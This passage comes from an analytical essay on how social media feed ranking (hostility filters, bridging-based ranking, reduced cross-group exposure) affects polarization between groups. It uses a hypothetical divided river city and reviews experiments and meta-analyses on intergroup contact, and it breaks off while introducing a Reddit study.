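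Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test how long the extra warmth lasted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Stray and colleagues treat the 2.1 degrees as close to their own 1.5, but the 2.1 is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between the parties, which comes partly from cooler feelings about one's own side. Both studies found a small effect in the same direction.

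### What people think the other side is like

Hostile posts can also mislead people about how hostile everyone else is. Many come from a few accounts, and a feed that promotes posts that get reactions makes those accounts look typical. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested a remedy on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the reach of extreme users.

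The engagement feed showed more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. The feed that gave extreme users less prominence showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. These findings cover what people saw and believed about others, not whether they liked the other party more. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the study provides little evidence about platforms where the two groups are similar in size.

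Published accounts disagree about how the calmer feed worked. The university says the feed ranked prolific posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear. But Brady told Kellogg Insight in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The difference matters to a platform in a divided city, because limiting how much any one account can dominate the feed requires no judgment about what counts as hostile and so is easier to defend to both sides.

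A feed that is too calm can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments that used simulated feeds with 7,295 participants. A bridging algorithm reduced emotional and moralizing partisan posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of these posts were. An east-bank user with a very mild feed might be unprepared for how angry people on the west bank are about the parade.

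Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues studied beliefs rather than feelings. According to the university's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short argumentative posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading three posts chosen by one of five methods. Those who read posts approved by their own political side were more polarized and less accurate afterward than those in any other group. They also rated the posts as more insightful.

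*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* compared five ways of choosing posts for a feed. Posts that both sides had approved increased agreement in some cases, and choosing posts expected to improve the group's accuracy led to better factual judgments than random or engagement-based ranking. The paper claims only "partial support" for both alternatives, the feeds had just three posts, and agreement about facts is not the same as trust. But the experiment does count against separation, because the feed of posts from people's own side did worst, even though people liked it.

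### What users do when hostile posts disappear

Some people look for hostile posts and may spend less time on a platform that hides them. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group of them. It removed any post or comment that the software expected at least three in ten readers to find toxic, which was 7% of what the group would have seen.

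Their activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index of measures such as time spent, reactions and clicks on advertisements. They spent 9% less time on Facebook and more time on other sites, mainly other social media. Curiosity can keep people reading things they would rather not have seen. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though some of the posts seemed to make them worse off.

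The experiment's most encouraging result is that participants' own posts, which the extension never hid, became on average 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If that held in the river city, hiding hostile posts would remove the riskiest exposures and, within weeks, make the remaining exchanges less likely to turn hostile. Participants may have posted fewer insults only because they saw fewer to answer, not because they had become less hostile, but other users would still receive fewer insults.

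A much larger experiment is a reason for caution. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform to replace the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Kalra classed abusive political posts as toxic if they attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

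That result came from people with a strong interest in such posts. They used the platform less, sought out posts that the feed no longer showed them, and reported spending more time on other apps. A survey of over 8,000 users, which could have detected a difference of about five percentage points, found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The 2-degree changes that other researchers found would probably be too small for such a survey to detect.

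The study tested a random feed, not a hostility filter. A random feed removes whatever a user likes, including romance and religion, which probably explains much of the 35% fall in time spent. It also raised exposure among users who had previously seen the least hatred. They saw about 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10, though they did not share more. A filter would not have raised their exposure. Still, the study suggests that a platform can improve its own hostility figures partly by driving its angriest users elsewhere.

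The results on engagement conflict. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change, while Stray and colleagues found that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Time on Facebook fell in both experiments that covered it, so a similar platform should expect to lose some engagement. On X, the loss may be close to zero.

### A filter that hides one side

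A hostility filter could itself separate the groups if it hid more posts from one bank than from the other. This imbalance could come from the people whose judgments train the filter. Many filters, including the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used, predict what share of human raters would call a text toxic.

Suppose 80% of the raters come from the east bank and 20% from the west. Each bank has a slogan that offends 40% of people on the other side and 5% on its own. The west bank's slogan then offends 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33% of raters, and the east bank's offends 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. A filter with a 30% cut-off hides the west bank's slogan and shows the east bank's, although each offends the other side equally. West bank residents would be right to complain that the filter treats them unfairly, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

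Classifiers also make more obvious mistakes. Stray and colleagues dropped Jigsaw's profanity measure because it flagged too many constructive posts, and its nuance measure because it mostly detected long comments. If people on one bank swear more among friends, a filter that used the profanity measure would hide more of their friendly posts.

A filter can be accurate and still hide more posts from one side. After an attack on the west bank, its residents may write angrier posts than usual, and a filter that applied the same standard to everyone would remove more of them. East-bank users would then see less of their neighbours just when the neighbours had most to tell them. It is hard to tell from the experiments how common this is. Piccardi and colleagues found that their change worked about equally well for supporters of both parties, but that could be true even if most of the hidden posts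 came from one party.

A platform can check for this by counting cross-group exposures in each direction before and after turning on the filter. If the filter hides a west-bank post from an east-bank user, the ranking system can replace it with a milder west-bank post, as in the example of the 1,000 replacements. Raters should come from both banks, and the platform should test the filter separately on each bank's ordinary speech. None of the trials described here held exposure constant in this way, so the position's central claim remains untested.

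### What happens to controversial topics

Ranking that rewards shared approval, known as bridging-based ranking, can hide whole subjects. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of this ranking raised the quality of the sites near the top but could also rank links about controversial topics lower.

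In the river city, for example, the proposal to hold the parade before the market opens had a diverse approval of 30%, which is high for a post about the parade. But a puppy post that half the people on each bank like scores 50%. If there are enough puppy posts, posts about the parade disappear from the feed, much as politics faded from Facebook's, and people on the two banks can no longer use the platform to settle the route.

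Milli and colleagues suggest that ranking take topics into account. A platform could reserve a share of the feed for local disputes and rank posts about the parade only against other posts about the parade. The Diverse Approval ranker worked roughly like this. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others of the same kind, and kept such posts at 15% of the feed or more. It also had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of the five rankers, though the trial can't show whether keeping politics in the feed was the reason. From mid-November its designers filtered out city and state politics to focus on national issues, so it would have dropped posts about the river city's parade.

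Approval from both sides doesn't guarantee that a post is decent, either. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority. A post blaming refugees for the flooded underpass could win likes on both banks and rise to the top of both feeds. People could also manipulate the signal with fake accounts that pose as members of the other side.

Reserved space protects the subject of a dispute but not every position on it. The parade posts that rank highest would be those that readers on both banks already like. If a west-bank woman writes that the police beat her brother at last year's parade, most east-bank readers may dislike the post, even if it is true and contains no insult. A hostility filter should not demote it, but a ranking that rewards shared approval would.

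## The case against treating low conflict as the goal

People who reject low conflict as a goal accept that a platform can make its feed quieter, but they think the quieter feed may be worse, because some quarrels expose an injustice or force officials to explain themselves. If a west-bank woman posts that the police beat her brother, east-bank readers who see the post will report it and reply angrily, so a ranking system trained to reduce reports and angry replies would push it down. But if her account is true, the quarrel over it may be how the city learns what its police are doing.

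Morton Deutsch, an American psychologist who helped found the study of conflict resolution, argued for much of his career that conflict is neither good nor bad in itself. Coleman (2018) writes in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions* that Deutsch saw conflict as a normal part of life and as central to just political reform. Deutsch also studied how people, including those who benefit from an injustice, come to notice it after living with it.

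### Constructive and destructive conflict

In *Conflicts: Productive and Destructive*, Deutsch (1969) wrote that a conflict exists whenever people's activities are incompatible, so that one gets in the way of another. Nobody has to be angry, or even aware of it. One of his examples was a closet he shared with his wife. If she put things in his space without his knowledge, he might be annoyed at how cramped it was but not realize there was a conflict, or he might blame their son.

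West-bank residents could similarly face four-hour waits at their clinic for years without knowing that the east bank's clinic has twice the staff. A conflict metric would not detect this unfairness. Once somebody posted the staffing figures, hostile replies would raise measured conflict, although the unfairness had existed for years.

Deutsch called a conflict constructive if everyone involved ends up satisfied and feels they have gained, and destructive if everyone feels they have lost. Most conflicts fall somewhere between, and where they fall depends partly on how people see their goals. In an early experiment that Coleman describes, Deutsch had some groups of psychology students compete with their groupmates for grades, while in other groups everyone received the group's average. Disagreements arose in both, but counting them would not have shown that the competing students tended to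 treat them as fights to win, while the others tended to treat them as problems to solve together.

Deutsch argued that destructive conflict tends to spread. An argument about a parade route becomes an argument about who owns the city centre, and then about what sort of people live across the river. Each side turns from persuasion to threats and pushes aside its own conciliatory members. Deutsch also thought that the two sides stop communicating directly, or do so only to mislead, and rely on indirect sources instead. The resulting errors confirm what each side already suspected. A feed that cuts direct communication between the sides could help produce the same errors, which is a reason to doubt separation as a cure. But Deutsch was describing conflicts in general and did not test this on any media.

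Deutsch's definition is less helpful where one side ought to lose. If an inquiry confirms the woman's story and the police chief is dismissed, the chief will not be satisfied. Deutsch based his terms on the greatest good for the greatest number, but a majority could be content with an arrangement that treats a minority badly.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that political groups often want things that cannot be reconciled, so some groups will lose. In Mouffe's view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who try hard to defeat each other but accept each other's right to take part, rather than aim to remove conflict. Mouffe calls conflict between adversaries "agonistic" and conflict between enemies "antagonistic". An east-bank resident who writes "keep your parade off my street" is treating west-bank people as adversaries, while one who writes that they should have no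 say in the city is treating them as enemies.

Even this tolerant view has limits. Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* reserves the category of enemy for those who reject the basis of pluralist democracy. Somebody has to decide who belongs in that category, and a government or majority may be tempted to include its critics.

Many peacebuilders use a related idea, conflict transformation, associated with John Paul Lederach. They see recurring conflict as a product of deeper problems, including injustice, and try to address those problems while changing how people conduct the conflict. If riots return every summer because west bank residents have no seat on the committee that approves parade routes, a calmer feed might prevent one riot, but the residents would still have no seat.

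In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri draw on all three thinkers. They want platforms to reward constructive conflict over destructive conflict. They call the suppression of all conflict "authoritarian pacification" because it imposes quiet without settling the dispute. They also reject supporting every side, which would let the sides escalate unchecked. They don't want platforms to judge which movements are right, because they think platforms are unfit to hold that power.

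That aim is sensible but hard to build into a ranking system. The essay suggests starting by measuring and reducing affective polarization. But a true report of police violence could make west-bank readers dislike the east bank more, especially if most of the officers live there. A system that penalized posts for their predicted effect on dislike might demote the woman's post because of the information that made it worth reading. Judging the post by its content would be safer. The post accuses particular officers of a particular act and doesn't say that everyone on the east bank is violent.

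### Contact can quiet people too

Critics have raised the same objection to contact between groups. Most contact research measures whether the better-off group becomes less prejudiced, but critics such as the psychologist John Dixon ask how contact affects the worse-off group. A west-bank cleaner who becomes friends with her east-bank employer may conclude that relations are basically fair, or may just feel less angry, and either could make her less likely to join a march. Researchers call this the "ironic" effect of contact.

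*Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. It examined three outcomes: whether people thought their group faced injustice, whether they took or intended to take collective action such as protests and petitions, and whether they supported reparative policies such as affirmative action. The first column of figures shows the correlation between contact and each outcome. The last two columns use only the studies that measured both good and bad encounters, and show the correlation with each kind after controlling for the other.

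| Outcome | All studies | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Collective action | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Support for reparative policies | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The overall correlations are small. Suppose half of the west bank has a lot of contact with the east bank and half has little, and the west bank as a whole splits evenly on whether the city treats it unfairly. A correlation of −0.07 would mean that 46.5% of those with more contact think it does, compared with 53.5% of those with less. The uncertainty range for collective action includes zero. Reimer and Sengupta estimated that between a quarter and just over a third of studies would find a positive correlation, depending on the outcome. In one Canadian study, for example, Inuit with more exposure to non-Indigenous people perceived more discrimination against Inuit.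 The clearest support for the critics came from studies of direct, positive contact among adults, where the correlation with perceived injustice was −0.13.

Almost all the evidence comes from surveys taken at a single time, so it can't show that contact changed anyone's mind. Other explanations are possible. Activists may avoid making friends in the better-off group, and richer members of a disadvantaged group may both meet more outsiders and suffer less discrimination. Reimer and Sengupta call for field experiments and studies that follow people over time.

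The last two columns suggest that friendship may have little to do with the difference. It may come instead from people who have been insulted or treated unfairly, who see more injustice and are readier to act. People who have more good encounters with the advantaged group also tend to have fewer bad ones. Once the researchers accounted for the bad ones, there was no longer clear evidence that good ones were linked to less support for change.

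If that explanation is right, critics of quiet feeds should worry more about hostility filters than about friendly contact. A filter that hides east-bank contempt from west-bank users may also hide evidence of how some of their neighbours see them. It would be perverse to keep insulting people so that they stay politically active, and most of them would presumably rather not put up with insults for that reason. But a filter could hide an insult from its target while still letting a west-bank civil rights group search for and count such posts.

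A 2020 survey of 12,997 people in 69 countries by Hässler and colleagues found a different pattern among advantaged groups. It measured contact and support for change in many ways. The average correlation between the two was 0.20 among ethnic majorities, compared with −0.04 among ethnic minorities and −0.09 among sexual and gender minorities. If contact affects support, a gain among the majority could outweigh a small loss among the minority in a vote that the majority decides. Like the other surveys, this one can't show whether it does.

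One measure, willingness to work with the other group for justice, correlated mostly positively with contact in every group. Some experiments also suggest that what people say during contact matters. According to Reimer and Sengupta, contact increased disadvantaged people's intention to act when their partners acknowledged that the inequality was unjust. If an east-bank baker writes only about flour, a west-bank reader might be no more inclined to protest than before. If he also writes that the clinics should have equal staff, she may be more willing to campaign, and to do it with him.

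### Who needs to be seen

Separating two groups shrinks the smaller group's audience by a larger share, even when a platform applies the same limits to both. Suppose a city has 900,000 adults on the east bank of its river and 100,000 on the west, and each post's views are initially split between the banks in the same proportion. If the platform removes three quarters of the views that cross the river, a west-bank writer loses 67.5% of her views, because nine in ten came from the east bank, while an east-bank writer loses 7.5%.

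Political influence is just as uneven. If everyone took part in a citywide vote on the clinics, the west bank would need more than 400,000 east-bank votes to win. The east bank could win without any west-bank votes, so its residents can ignore the west bank and still govern. West-bank residents therefore need east-bank voters to know about the problem, although knowing about it does not guarantee that those voters will sympathize.

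Minorities may also have the most to gain from a calmer feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, online harassment particularly affects women, people of colour and minority groups, and often spills over into offline violence. Some people who might calm an argument, especially women, stay away because the space is too toxic. But content moderation also often harms the groups it is meant to protect. Abuse could silence a west-bank woman if the platform moderates too little, and a filter could silence her if it moderates too much. She can judge better than an engineer which would be worse for her.

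### What an unfiltered feed silences

Violence silences many people, some of them permanently, though critics of low-conflict feeds sometimes write as if conflict gave everyone a voice. In 2014 a rumour spread on Facebook that two Muslim men in Mandalay, Myanmar, had raped a Buddhist woman. A mob gathered outside the accused men's teashop, and two people died in the clashes that followed. Slowing that rumour would have reduced conflict, probably without any loss to democratic debate.

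A platform that stopped trying to reduce conflict would still be choosing whose posts people see. Ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that provoke a response. Former US senator Ben Sasse reported that celebrities who tried to stop stoking outrage saw their numbers fall and went back to it. A chronological feed favours people who post constantly. No feed is neutral, so the objection to low conflict as a goal has to be that it is a poor thing to favour, not that it interferes with neutrality.

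Platforms can reduce harm without judging what a post says. WhatsApp gradually lowered the number of groups a user can forward a message to at once, and inflammatory rumours spread far less. But the limit applies to true reports too, so it would slow the west-bank woman's account of the beating. Residents might accept that delay on the night of a riot but not in an ordinary week.

Users also have good reasons to want less hostility. An east-bank nurse who has worked a night shift has no obligation to spend an hour reading insults before bed, and other people's right to speak does not give them a right to her attention. But wanting to avoid insults does not mean she wants to stop hearing from people on the west bank, and a platform should not assume that it does.

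### Who may decide

One answer is to leave the choice to users. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that argues against most proposed regulation of feeds, favours this approach in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*. Its example is Bluesky, where users can add software that filters posts to their own taste. The nurse could use a filter that hides insults even if her neighbour did not.

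User choice can still produce separation. If most east-bank users chose to hide the west bank, a west-bank writer would lose nearly as many readers as she would if the platform had hidden it for them. Changing the feed may not help either. The R Street Institute cites an experiment in which people who were switched to a chronological feed became more likely to click on partisan news. Few people will adjust a filter, so most will get the platform's default.

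In the United States, platforms have a strong legal claim to make that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that when platforms use their own standards to choose and order posts, "they are making expressive choices", which the First Amendment protects. That supports a platform's right to run a calm feed, much as a newspaper may refuse angry letters, but it does not show that users have agreed to the policy. The newspaper comparison is also weaker if a system learned to separate the banks by itself, because no editor chose that policy and perhaps nobody at the company knows about it.

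States could overrule platforms, but a government often has a stake in the conflict, as Myanmar again shows. Facebook accepted an independent report's conclusion that people had used its platform to incite violence there. The military groups that had used it to incite intergroup violence later restricted the platform to prevent opposition to their coup.

Democratic governments could misuse such powers less openly. A US bill from 2021 would have made platforms liable for health misinformation that their algorithms promoted, and let the health secretary define the term. A similar law on divisive posts would let a minister decide whether a complaint about the police was divisive. The R Street Institute's warning about state control seems right here, but that doesn't mean governments should do nothing.

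The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to civic discourse and to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. They must also offer a version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling users. These rules give officials less say over individual posts than a legal definition of divisive speech would. But a platform could still cite falling counts of hostile replies as proof that it had reduced a risk to civic discourse, so an assessment should also report whether the groups see less of each other.

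### Chosen and hidden separation

An east-bank woman who mutes west-bank accounts after a week of abuse knows why she no longer sees their posts, and she can unmute them. She is unlikely to assume that people on the west bank are content. If a ranking system hides the same accounts without telling her, she may believe she is seeing posts from the whole city. When she sees nothing about the clinic, she may conclude that nobody is complaining about it.

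Hidden separation also misleads the people whose posts it hides. The system showed the west-bank woman's post about her brother to almost nobody across the river, so few people there had a chance to respond. She sees only that nobody answered, and may think that thousands of people read it and didn't care. She might reasonably become more hostile to the east bank as a result.

A platform could avoid much of this by offering two separate settings, one for less hostility and one for fewer posts from the other group. It would then have to check that the first setting did not have the same effect as the second. It could also tell each user what share of her feed comes from the other bank, for example that west-bank posts fell from 10% in May to 2% in June, and let her restore the earlier share.

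## Does seeing another group in a feed work like meeting its members?

If west-bank posts fall from 10% to 2% of an east-bank user's feed, telling her so helps her only if the missing posts were worth seeing. She might have scrolled past them without changing how she felt about the west bank. How much she has lost depends on whether seeing a post does any of the good that meeting its author might have done.

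There is reason to expect that seeing another group in a feed reduces prejudice only weakly, if at all. Pettigrew thought contact reduces prejudice in several ways, including by correcting false beliefs and by creating friendships. A feed can correct false beliefs because that takes only exposure, but people can't become friends unless they respond to each other.

In the experiments below, researchers added posts from the other side, cut posts from people's own side, or took people off a platform altogether. None did exactly what the imagined platform did, which was to hide one group's posts from another. It is useful to compare all the results with 0.08 standard deviations, the average effect of contact by itself in Lowe's review.

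### Adding posts from the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and non-profit groups on the other political side. Participants did not know in advance what it would repost. To check that they were reading, the researchers paid them up to $18 more for weekly quizzes, which included a question about an animal picture that the account had posted and then deleted.

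Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who did not. Among those who answered every question about the messages correctly, the estimate was 0.60 points, but only 53 people did so. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval for Democrats from about 0.07 points more liberal to 0.03 points more conservative, so any effect on them was probably tiny in either direction.

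The survey asked about policy, so this result doesn't prove that seeing opponents makes people hate them, though people often cite it that way. A Republican can become surer about taxes without liking Democrats any less. Bail and colleagues also point out that the political elites whose messages people saw are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that seeing more politics of any kind might have had the same effect. The nearest equivalent in the river city would be to fill an east-bank feed with speeches by west-bank councillors.

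In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) did measure feelings, using a milder intervention and a far larger sample. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, Levy offered some of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others subscriptions to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, while a control group received no offer. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Levy paid nobody to subscribe or read, and Facebook's software determined which of the outlets' posts appeared in users' feeds.

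Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Those offered news from the other side were 0.03 standard deviations less affectively polarized than those offered news from their own side. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimate was 0.06. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 0.58 degrees for those offered news from the other side and by 0.96 degrees for those who subscribed because of the offer. Levy found no effect on political opinions, and the estimate was precise.

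Levy's main comparison resembles separation more closely than Bail's does, because it is between a feed with more of the other side and a feed with more of one's own. If its effect of 0.03 standard deviations carried over to the river city, about 15,000 more people in a million would accept a neighbour from the other bank. That is a worthwhile gain, but well under half of what the same calculation gives for contact. It is less certain that the benefit came from seeing more of the other side rather than from not seeing more of one's own, because people in the control group were more likely to finish the second survey, which makes any comparison with them less reliable.

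Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from outlets they had just subscribed to if those outlets opposed their political views. Levy suspects that the software selected posts based on people's past behaviour, which would reduce exposure to the other side even without a reward for reducing conflict.

### Two weeks of posts from East Jerusalem

Weiss, Siegel and Scacco, in *Outgroup Avoidance*, tried a similar experiment in Jerusalem, where the divide is more severe than the one between American parties. Jewish Israelis live mostly in the west of the city and Palestinians mostly in the east. The researchers worked with a Jewish-Palestinian organization that translates Facebook posts between Arabic and Hebrew. Of 6,153 Jewish users in West Jerusalem who agreed to take part, they randomly chose some to receive about one translated Palestinian post a day for 14 days. According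 to Facebook's figures, 92% of the chosen users saw the posts.

The posts were mostly grim accounts of arrests, destroyed property and harassment by the Israeli authorities, which are also much of what Palestinians write about on their neighbourhood pages. The researchers analysed public pages from both parts of the city and found that one post in five on the eastern pages mentioned the occupation. People on the western pages wrote about concerts, catering and lost property, and fewer than one in a hundred of their posts mentioned Palestinians, violence or the conflict.

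Exposure did not change how participants felt about Palestinians, whether they thought Palestinians wanted peace, how much empathy they reported or how interested they were in Palestinian views. But only 1,270 people answered any part of the final survey. Judging by the published estimates and p-values, the results could rule out a benefit larger than about 0.08 or 0.09 (apparently in standard deviations) on three of the four measures, but were much less precise on the fourth. The survey could therefore have missed an effect about as large as contact usually has.

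The researchers later showed all 6,153 people an advertisement inviting them to follow the organization's page. Those who had seen the Palestinian posts were 0.6 percentage points less likely to accept. People had clicked on those posts about twelve times as often as on a typical promoted post. But only 5% left a reaction, most often an angry or laughing face, and the 3% who commented were mostly annoyed at having to see the posts. A platform that counted angry reactions as conflict would have recorded a rise and withdrawn the posts, although the survey found no sign that anyone had come to dislike Palestinians more.

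Weiss and colleagues think the posts failed because people avoid this kind of material. In a follow-up survey, they offered 1,210 Jewish Israelis a choice of posts by secular Jews, religious Jews, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Palestinians. When people could choose as many kinds as they liked, 32% included the Palestinian posts, but only 18% picked them when limited to one kind, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Many of those who declined said they expected to feel uncomfortable or angry, or that reading the posts wouldn't change anything. The researchers then tried six ways of persuading people to look at the posts, and only payment clearly worked.

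That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A reader who took in every word about an arrest might feel sorry for the woman arrested, resent the accusation against the police, or both, and the average would still be near zero. The result is also little evidence about milder posts, such as the baker's post about flour, because the study didn't include them.

### Less from one's own side

The next experiment did involve mostly everyday posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), academics and Meta staff changed the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting American users for three months around the 2020 election. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each user's friends, Pages and groups, then ranked all posts from like-minded ones lower, including posts that weren't about politics. The table converts the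 published proportions into posts seen on a typical day.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Own political side | 143 | 92 |
| Other political side | 55 | 71 |
| Neither | 68 | 92 |
| Total | about 267 | about 255 |

Participants saw about 51 fewer posts a day from their own side but only 16 more from the other. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap. Participants also became more likely to engage with the remaining like-minded posts and less likely to engage with any given post from the other side, which partly offset the change.

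Surveys after the election showed no detectable change in any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. For Facebook users in general, Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each outcome, and larger than about 0.1 on affective polarization. Among participants, the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Lowe's average for contact. But 0.1 is not a tight limit for a whole population, since an effect of that size would amount to 50,000 people in the river city.

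Of these results, this one counts most against the hope that ordinary exposure builds goodwill. Political posts make up about 7% of what a typical American sees on Facebook, so most of the 16 extra posts a day were probably about everyday things like family, meals and pets. Over three months, participants would have seen about 1,400 extra posts from the other side, yet their feelings toward it did not measurably change.

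One possible reason is that users didn't know which posts came from supporters of the other party. They couldn't tell from a photograph of a dog that its owner votes Republican, but Facebook's software may have counted the photograph as exposure to the other party. In a city where a surname or a street identifies a person's community, an east-bank user would at least learn from the same photograph that people on the west bank keep dogs. It is unclear whether that would do any good.

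The experiment also tested the opposite of the change that worries critics of separation. It reduced like-minded posts, whereas a feed that separated the banks would add more. The researchers chose not to add posts because they thought it might be unethical, and they warn that doing so could increase polarization by more than removing some reduces it.

Facebook's null result also does not apply to every feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political opinions more conservative. The switch changed the whole mix of posts, so the study cannot isolate the effect of seeing more or less of the other party, but it does show that a feed can change what people think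 within seven weeks.

### A week off Facebook

Taking people off a platform removes exposure to the other group, along with nearly everything else. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) had people stay off Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the genocide at Srebrenica, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than eight thousand Bosniak Muslims. Arguments about the war flare up around the commemoration every year, so the researchers predicted that people who stayed off Facebook would feel better about the other groups.

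Leaving Facebook for a week apparently lowered people's regard for other ethnic groups. The 159 people who deactivated their accounts scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on an index of that regard than the 194 who kept them. The index combined a feeling thermometer with questions about social distance, willingness to cooperate and the traits of the other groups. Being off Facebook also made people less anxious.

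To find an explanation, the researchers looked at how people had used the spare time. Many had spent it with friends and family. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, says in CSMaP's *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization?*, a summary from their centre at New York University, that this led them to suspect people were spending more time with their own ethnic group. In the week of the Srebrenica anniversary, some of their conversations were presumably about the war.

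The researchers therefore divided participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook clearly lowered people's regard for other groups in the less mixed towns but had no effect in the more mixed ones. If this is right, Facebook mattered where people had few other chances to come across the other groups, while people in mixed towns still met them at work or in the shops.

The team had not planned this comparison, and the main result is also uncertain. With a standard error of 0.105, an estimate must be at least about 0.21 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the effect. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.45. More people also dropped out of the deactivation group than the other group, though those who left looked much like those who stayed.

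Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus, an island divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. This time leaving Facebook had no significant effect on how people felt about the other group. In the 2021 part of the sample, the effect depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, as it had in Bosnia. Leaving Facebook also reduced anxiety again. Because the study does not rule out a modest effect on attitudes, this result weakens the claim that leaving Facebook harms ethnic relations but does not show that leaving is harmless.

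The idea that offline life matters has held up somewhat better, but it is still uncertain because the pattern appeared in only part of a replication. A much larger test may settle the question. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes a plan from December 2025 to reduce people's social media use for two weeks in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 participants.

Neither deactivation study isolates the effect of seeing posts from the other group, because people who leave Facebook also lose relatives' posts, local news and several hours of scrolling. The Bosnian result is still a problem for a platform that assumes reducing exposure is safe, because people who saw less of each other online were still affected and talked to other people instead.

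### Letting people answer

In all these experiments, people saw the other side without interacting with it. In two experiments published in 2022, Erik Santoro and David Broockman instead paired American strangers from opposite parties for video calls and randomly assigned the topic. Pairs who described their perfect day came away much warmer toward the other party, but pairs who talked about their disagreements, such as why each supported their own party, did not. The warmth faded over the following months, and neither kind of call did much to strengthen people's commitment to democratic norms.

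A year later, Aidan Combs and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans became less polarized after discussing a contentious policy issue, especially if the exchange was civil. They paid participants to chat anonymously on an app and compared them with people who wrote an essay on the same prompts.

It isn't clear why arguing helped in one case and not in the other. It may be easier to disagree with an anonymous stranger over text than with someone whose face you can see, and the two teams measured polarization somewhat differently. Both results fit Lowe's finding that contact experiments had larger effects online, but a feed seldom involves a conversation between two people who have agreed to talk.

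### Crossing over on Reddit

Exchange between groups does not guarantee goodwill. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) examined 305,217 comments about relations between the two countries, drawn from ten communities on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. Six of the communities centred on India, one on Pakistan, and three, such as r/worldnews, on neither. About half the comments came from six crises, beginning with a bombing in Kashmir in 2019 and ending with four days of missile and drone strikes in 2025.

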